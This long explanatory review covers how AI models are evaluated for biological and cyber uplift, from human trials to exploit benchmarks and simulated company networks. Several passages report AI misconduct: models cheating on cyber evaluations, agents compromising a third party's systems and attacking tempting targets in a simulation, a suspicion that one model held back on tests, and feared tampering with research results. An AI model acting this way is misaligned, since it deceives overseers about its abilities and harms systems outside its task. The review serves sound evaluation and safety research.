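OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI published it on 31 January 2024 as early work under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it had drafted the month before for judging dangerous models.

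OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each on a different agent and process, so that no participant would learn how to carry out a whole attack. A specialist marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist confirmed the marks.

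The main measure was accuracy, meaning whether an answer included the key steps. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. On completeness, which measured the detail needed to carry out those steps, the differences were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift.

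GPT-4 may have made people's answers more complete partly because it writes long, detailed text, whereas people searching the web don't always write down everything they find. OpenAI found no time savings, although the experts who tested GPT-4 earlier had sometimes saved hours. Most people in this study needed only 20 to 30 minutes for each task, so there was much less time to save.

The trial can't establish whether GPT-4 helps experts more than students, even though the experts' accuracy scores improved more, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which OpenAI kept from the students for security reasons. The students used the ordinary version. An automated text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', and students spent some of their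 time trying to get round the safeguards. The special version also wrote longer lists and gave more figures. The students may have gained less because they knew less biology, because the model refused, or because the ordinary version gave less detailed answers. Giving both versions to both groups would have separated these explanations.

### What 25 people per group can show

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the model had no effect. This protects them against false alarms. It doesn't protect them against missing a real effect, which depends on the trial's power, the chance that it will produce a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest effect they can detect that reliably is about

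d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

where d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For n = 25, d is about 0.8. An effect of that size is large: the average person with the model would do better than nearly 80% of the people without it.

Suppose scores on one of OpenAI's tasks had a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest rise the trial could reliably detect would then be about 1.6 points. If GPT-4 raised scores by 0.88 points, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Halving the smallest detectable effect would take four times as many people, or about 100 in each group.

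Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's scoring rule gave people who missed an early step no credit for the later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. Such a rule can spread the scores out, which may have made a real difference between the groups even harder to see.

The lack of a significant result is therefore only weak reassurance, because a trial this small would find no significant effect whether the model was harmless or helped people a fair amount. OpenAI acknowledged this, and added that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. It also didn't know how large an increase would be dangerous, so even a significant result would have been hard to interpret.

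### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI compared its groups on many combinations of measure, task and type of participant. Each extra comparison is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. With ten independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each has to pass at 0.5%, and the smallest effect that groups of 25 can reliably detect rises from about 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. (OpenAI tested only for improvement, which lowers both figures slightly.)

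Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He wrote that it suits researchers who try many ideas and report whichever works, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. According to a footnote in OpenAI's paper, the difference would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction. With that footnote and the paper's warnings about relying on significance, OpenAI came close to conceding his point in advance.

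Marcus is right about the main question, because the correction makes sense for finding out which tasks GPT-4 helps with, but not whether it helps overall. Some of his other evidence is weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coins all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in one group could have raised its results on every task.

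Marcus also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 had no effect, chance would still split five high scorers at least that unevenly in its favour about 17% of the time. Choosing total accuracy as the decisive measure after seeing the results would also be suspect. He called for a larger trial with a single test registered in advance, which would solve both problems.

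### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published in the same month, reported an experiment in which the research organisation RAND asked teams of three to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model called LLM A in the report, and one had the internet and another model, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person, compared with the five hours OpenAI allowed.

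Four specialists scored the 12 plans for biology and four others scored them for practical operations, both on a scale from 1 to 9. RAND combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, so that a strong score could not make up for a very low one. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it 2.37 overall, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

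Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The 0.22-point difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 were not capable enough to help plan such an attack.

Twelve plans are too few to support such a firm conclusion. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would be sizeable for plans averaging about 3.5. The low scores are better evidence, since none of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack. But that was also true of the plans from teams without a model, so it mainly shows that the task was hard for everyone.

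Refusals also affected the result. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The RAND exercise therefore measured what the models added with their safeguards on, while OpenAI's experts used a model with its refusals removed. Walsh observed that independent researchers don't automatically get access to such models, and that companies that have them face a perceived conflict of interest when they study their own products.

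Results from three extra teams showed how much scores depended on who was on the team. Two of these teams knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of all 15. The third, which was skilled at getting round safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24, but apparently because it read the scientific literature carefully, judging by its chat logs. Its score was also somewhat inflated, because it was given without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Because teams differed this much, RAND would have needed many more of them to isolate the effect of the models.

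### Written tasks with stronger models

By 2025 the leading models outscored most specialists on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could use that knowledge. They used eight sets of computer-based tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to AI could choose among several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

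Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between having access to the models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the two sets of longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of these 47 to one condition.

Beginners with the models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is probably a ratio of odds, not scores, because the largest rise on any single set was about fourfold. If so, a beginner who would answer 10% of questions correctly without the models would answer about 32% correctly with them. The effect is large either way, and the whole interval is far above 1. The main weakness is that the results on six of the eight sets come from only ten people.

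Experts who used the internet but no AI had also attempted four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. The comparison favors the beginners, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one test of virology problems, experts averaged 22%, assisted beginners 28%, and the latest models alone 55 to 61%. Many beginners evidently failed to ask the right questions or recognise the right answers. The safeguards hindered them less than in RAND's exercise, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

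### A trial in a real laboratory

Participants in all of these trials produced only text. Making a biological weapon also takes physical work, and a good written procedure may be of little use to someone who has never used a pipette. The Los Alamos study tested practical skill by asking employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment, with or without a language model. It was too small to give a significant result, but it helped to show how such experiments could be run.

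*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a full laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions.

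Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, and they had registered their main measure in advance, as Marcus had wanted OpenAI to do.

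That measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

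Active Site had tried to avoid this. It chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than either expected. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The predictions still show that a very large effect was expected, and it did not appear. A co-author of the trial wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

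The rest of the evidence suggests a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it was one of many comparisons. The model group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

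Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to pool these partial results from all five tasks. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the AI models helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It still suggests that a fourfold uplift in the laboratory was unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

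### Why the written and hands-on results differ

The Zhang and Hong trials used largely the same generation of models, so a much better model in one trial can't explain why uplift was large on a computer and small in the laboratory. The trials used different measures and participants, which makes 4.16 and 1.42 hard to compare directly, but the difference is still too large to ignore.

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The participants' experience partly fits this explanation. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to see them as less useful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

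But tacit knowledge can't be the full explanation. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, though specialists had expected the task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on beginners' lack of experience.

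The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and then join them by a suitable method. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group requested the correct pieces but only 12 of them succeeded, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

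Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempts. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so others advised to make the same choices might have succeeded less often. Still, a large share of the failures came at a step done entirely on a computer, where better models could help.

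Beginners are poorly equipped to catch such errors. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A wrong answer loses one mark on a written test, but in the laboratory it can waste days of work, and a person has to get every essential step right to finish.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find a larger uplift. The 2025 null result is therefore poor evidence about current models, although corrected advice alone does not show how large their uplift is.

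Trials like this take a long time. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year, to check the quicker tests that companies can repeat for every model. Some models would then be in use for months before anyone knew how much they helped in a laboratory. Under the proposal, this delay is acceptable only where a company could still tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it can't do for a model whose weights it has already published.

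## Test tasks that stand in for real attacks

Trials with human participants are too slow to run on every model, because a company may have only a few weeks to test a model before releasing it. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI released the model four days later. On that schedule, testers need tasks that a model can attempt by itself and that they can score quickly.

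Testers also need tasks that hurt nobody. A realistic test of whether a model can help start an epidemic would risk starting one, and a successful test attack on a hospital's computers would be a real attack. Testers therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe, scorable substitutes for the harmful act. How informative a score is depends on how closely the task matches that act.

### From a threat to a score

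Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how, and with what resources. They then look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most people who would otherwise succeed. They write a harmless task that needs the same skill as the bottleneck, then choose a rule for scoring it.

For example, a criminal gang might want to steal company data but be unable to because none of its members can write exploits. To test whether a model could supply that skill, evaluators give it a copy of a program with a real flaw, on an isolated machine, and ask it to write an exploit. The score is the share of flaws for which the model's exploit works.

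An error early in this chain carries through to the end. If the gang could buy exploits, even a perfect test of exploit-writing would reveal little about the danger from the gang.

Even when a task tests the right bottleneck, its score can be misleading for two reasons. The task may be easier than the real act because the testers have removed obstacles that a real attacker would face, so a high score overstates the danger. The task may also measure something other than the ability, such as whether the model has memorized a published answer, refuses to help, or finds a loophole in the test, which can make the score too high or too low.

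### Biology: knowledge and failed experiments

The usual threat model in biology is a person with limited training who wants to make a known biological weapon. Designers of early tests assumed that such a person mainly lacks knowledge. The best-known public test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most hazardous facts. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right.

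These questions are easy to mark, but they leave out most of what makes the work difficult. Producing the right answer is much harder than recognising it among four options, and a beginner in a laboratory has no such list. Testers have therefore moved towards troubleshooting, on the theory that experiments often fail and beginners can't work out why. In ProtocolQA, for instance, the model is given a laboratory procedure with an error added and a description of the disappointing result, and has to identify what to change. OpenAI has used a version without the answer options.

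The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems in virus research, often with a picture. To get a question right, a model has to mark every true statement in a list and none of the false ones. Specialists averaged 22% on the test, and the latest models in the Zhang trial scored 55 to 61%.

By late 2026 the results had become mixed. OpenAI sorts dangerous biological abilities into two levels, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for each. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and slightly better on the Critical ones. An outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Two leading experts found the model weak at devising threats. SecureBio found it highly capable, with some scores up and others down, but saw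 no clear jump from earlier models.

When testers disagree this much about one model, they are probably measuring different skills. Mowshowitz suspected a separate problem, that the model had recognised the tests and held back.

SecureBio also had to distinguish what the model could do from what it refused to do. It tested several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. An early version without the external filters rarely refused the test requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, so the task could no longer measure the model's knowledge.

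### Do the biology tests overstate the help?

Critics argue that high scores on these tests overstate how much a model helps a real person. Their best evidence comes from the trials with human participants. In Active Site's trial, beginners could use models from the generation that was outscoring specialists on written tests, but they completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

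Part of the reason is that whoever writes a test question has already noticed that the experiment failed, picked out the relevant details and made sure that there is an answer. A beginner has to do all of this alone. This may be why beginners in the Zhang trial did much worse on the virology test with the models' help than the models did on their own.

The tests also measure each step separately, but building a weapon requires completing all of them. A score of 90% on separate questions is therefore very different from a 90% chance of success. If a project has ten steps and a person gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right on the first attempt is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This underestimates the chances of a patient attacker, who can repeat failed steps.

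The developers' main reply is that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI argued in its 2024 biology trial. On this view, a high score is a reason to add safeguards even if nobody has shown that the model makes beginners dangerous. Some evidence also suggests that the written tests are closer to the bottleneck than the critics suppose. Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures in Active Site's DNA task to choices participants made at a computer.

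The critics are right that nobody can convert a score on the Virology Capabilities Test into a number of extra people able to make a virus. But the tests can be defended without such a conversion. They were most useful when models did badly on them, because a model that can't explain why a simple experiment failed is unlikely to be a good tutor. Models now do well, which removes that reassurance but doesn't prove that they are dangerous.

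### AI research: engineering tasks

AI research is a concern because a model able to do it could help build more capable models faster than people can check them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also describes a subtler harm, in which a model alters test results or misleads researchers about experiments while its work looks ordinary and causes no immediate damage.

Here testers can use the real activity, since training a small model harms nobody. They need proxies for a different reason: a research project can take months and has no answer key. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore cover pieces of the job that have a clear measure of success:

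| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing |
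| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition and rank well against reference solutions |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra reached its High level for AI self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Mowshowitz called Astra's gain on NanoGPT a huge jump. He thought the five tests were good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company, but did not give a great picture by themselves.

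That seems fair, because in each of these tasks somebody has already decided what is worth doing and how to measure it. Much of a researcher's skill is in making those decisions, and in giving up on an idea that isn't working. The tests also provide little evidence about the tampering that OpenAI fears. A model that can speed up training may have the skill to corrupt an experiment, but whether it would do so depends on its propensities.

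### METR's time horizon

Scores on different tests are hard to combine, because a score of 60% on an easy test may show less capability than 20% on a hard one. METR, the group that tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, uses the time a skilled person needs for the same tasks as a common scale. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve like the one from educational testing. The logarithm of the human time takes the place of difficulty:

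P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and a is 1, the model would complete about 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks no longer than about an hour and a half.

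A model with a four-hour horizon may therefore finish a task in ten minutes or fail after two days, and it can't necessarily do every four-hour job a manager might give it. The figure also depends on the choice of tasks. METR needs tasks with clear instructions and a reliable way to check the result, while ordinary work often involves vague goals, other people and years of background knowledge.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied the same idea to hacking. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors, because models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard. It still uses them to follow a trend across many models. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete by themselves had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

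### Cybersecurity: from puzzles to real flaws

Cybersecurity has the best-developed proxy tasks, because testers can copy a real program onto an isolated machine and let a model attack it. The oldest kind is a hacking puzzle called capture the flag. The puzzle's designer hides secret text, the flag, in a small system with a deliberate weakness. A model passes if it submits the flag.

Scores on these puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). But the puzzles are poor imitations of real attacks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, lists their shortcomings as a lack of realism, limited complexity and little representation of the monitoring that defenders use. A puzzle is also guaranteed to have a way in, which a real attacker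 can't assume.

Researchers responded by collecting flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 of them, from 188 projects. The model gets the program's code and a description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw takes real skill, but it may only crash the program, and an attacker usually wants to make the program do something useful to them.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this further step with 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, the V8 engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. To prove that the exploit works, the model must retrieve a flag that it could reach only by running code without permission. A second AI system then reads the record of the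 attempt and checks that the model used the flaw it was given.

For the main runs, Wang and colleagues switched off the companies' misuse filters and several standard defences in the target software. They then repeated the successful attempts with the defences on.

| Model | Captured the flag by any route | Used the supplied flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
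| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |

By the official score, shown in the middle column, Mythos Preview solved 17% of the tasks and was well ahead of GPT-5.5. However, a real attacker can use any flaw that works. If every captured flag counts, regardless of the flaw used, the two models were almost level, at 25% and 23%. In the extra cases, the model had often found a more useful flaw near the one it was given. Sometimes it rejected the supplied flaw as useless and searched for another. The official rule makes models easier to compare, but it leaves out successes that matter for risk.

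The last column, however, shows that with common defences on, Mythos Preview lost more than two thirds of its successes and GPT-5.4 lost nearly all of them. A score from the undefended runs would therefore overstate how often these exploits would work on an up-to-date computer. Even the defended runs cover only part of an attack. For V8, the target was the engine running alone, not a complete browser.

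ExploitGym also shows how strongly safeguards can affect a score. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5's score fell from 120 to 0, and the model made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

### Models that cheat on the test

A model can also pass by attacking the test itself. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless someone reads the records, evaluators can't tell whether a model solved the problem or stole the answer.

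Cheating can also make a harmless task harmful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents working on ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then built a simulation from the benchmark's hardest tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

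This result concerns propensity, but it affects how testers should read capability scores. A model that cheats may get credit for tasks it can't do. If it cheats by breaking into a system better protected than the one in the test, it may also have shown that it is more capable than the test was designed to detect.

### Saturation and contamination

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a test of whether a model can develop a complete exploit from a given flaw. By September 2026, a model had reached the maximum score, so the test could no longer measure further gains. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, both without production safeguards.

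A test is saturated when the best models pass everything on it. In the educational-testing formula, the models' ability θ is so far above the difficulty b of every task that each chance of success is close to one. A model twice as good would get the same score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that a score of 100% shows that the test is exhausted, not that the ability is unlimited. Astra's perfect score is strong evidence that it can do these tasks, but it can't show how much more Astra could do or whether the next model is better.

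Contamination of the training data was a second reason to distrust the score. Researchers often publish explanations of a flaw once the software's maker has fixed it. If the training data included one, the model may remember the exploit instead of working it out. Remembering won't help an attacker with a new flaw, who needs a model that can reason about it.

OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, so it could not have learned about those flaws from published accounts. It scored far below 100% on them (39.0%, according to noze), and noze treats the drop as a measure of how much the choice of recent flaws matters. But the new flaws may also have been harder, so the drop can't be attributed to memory alone. Astra also used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

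Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports the scores that OpenAI published in November for flaws from the same three months. GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. GPT-6 Astra's score is higher in noze's report, at 39.0%, so comparing scores within one report is safer than comparing them across two. The test also has only 20 flaws, so each one accounts for five percentage points.

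Tests like this need constant replacement because by 2027, models will probably have trained on text that discusses the flaws of summer 2026. ExploitGym has some protection because full exploits for many of its flaws have never been published, and its second AI system is supposed to reject copies of known exploits. In one case, GPT-5.4 built an exploit from a flaw first reported after its training data ended.

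The surest way to avoid contamination is to ask a model to find flaws that nobody knows about. The security company Irregular does this with real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for Astra.

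GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited new flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But Infobae reports that Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved and that no model broke into a fully protected target. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's tests, but did much better on OpenAI's test on recent flaws. This may be because the newer model got better at exploiting a flaw once it had one, but not at finding flaws.

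### Simulated company networks

An exploit is one part of an attack on a company. The attacker also has to find useful machines, move between them, obtain passwords and recover from mistakes. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test the whole sequence.

One of them, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to take over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps is more informative than recording a pass or fail, since a model that regularly gets to step 30 is much closer to success than one that stops at step 3. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish a range of this kind, again with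 no active defences.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no deliberately planted way in. The model's one objective is to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network by recovering an administrator's password data.

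AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are very strong evidence that the model can do this task, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

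Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, rather than following a known method. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The range's machines ran automated protection, but no people or AI systems watched for intruders or responded to them. One important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

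AISI also misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. The models still had no login details. The result is therefore evidence about what they can do after getting a foothold, and doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. That is a serious gap, but the result is still relevant because real attackers often get their first foothold by tricking an employee.

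Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

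Zero Energy was saturated almost as soon as AISI used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Success rates can't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still can. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. An attacker with a fixed budget can try a cheaper attack on more companies. AISI plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the network and to test models from one starting position outside it and one inside.

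## When failing a test shows that a model lacks an ability

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the Zero Energy network when AISI tested it with one set of tools, instructions and limits. The model may well be unable to take over the network, but concluding this from those failures requires several more assumptions.

### Elicited and latent capability

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, scaffolding, more computing time or fine-tuning. A model's elicited capability is the performance it has shown under a given amount of this work. Its latent capability is the performance it has not yet shown but would show with modest further elicitation.

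An ability can go from latent to elicited without any change to the model. GPT-3's skill at solving problems step by step was latent when the model came out, and researchers later elicited it by finding the right prompt. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes many such cases, some of them long after a model's release.

Elicited capability is fairly easy to establish because somebody has observed it, but latent capability is harder because it concerns what a model would do in conditions nobody has tried. An engineer could work out from a car's engine that it can do 150 km/h, even if the car has never left a town centre. Nobody can yet determine a language model's abilities from its weights as reliably, so evaluators have to infer them mostly from its behaviour.

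### Competence and performance

Psychologists have the same problem with infants and animals, which often know more than they show. They borrow Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, because they know the right form.

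The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argued that researchers should apply this distinction to machines. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. In puppet shows, infants stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

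Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

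Firestone gives the example of nine image-recognition networks that easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks chose between the same two answers as people did, and poor image resolution was not the cause, so the most likely explanation is that they really lacked the ability.

The main objection is that it can be hard to tell an obstacle from a missing part of the ability. A person who loses track of a very long sentence still knows the grammar, but a model that loses track halfway through a 32-step attack on a network seems to lack part of what the attack requires. Firestone acknowledges that the theoretical status of the distinction is still in dispute. The distinction also lets people explain away any failure by blaming another obstacle.

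When a model fails a test of a dangerous capability, evaluators can ask whether someone who wanted to do harm could remove the limit that caused the failure. If a user could fix the model's poor memory with a simple note-taking program, evaluators should treat the poor memory as an obstacle rather than a lack of ability.

### Ability as success when trying

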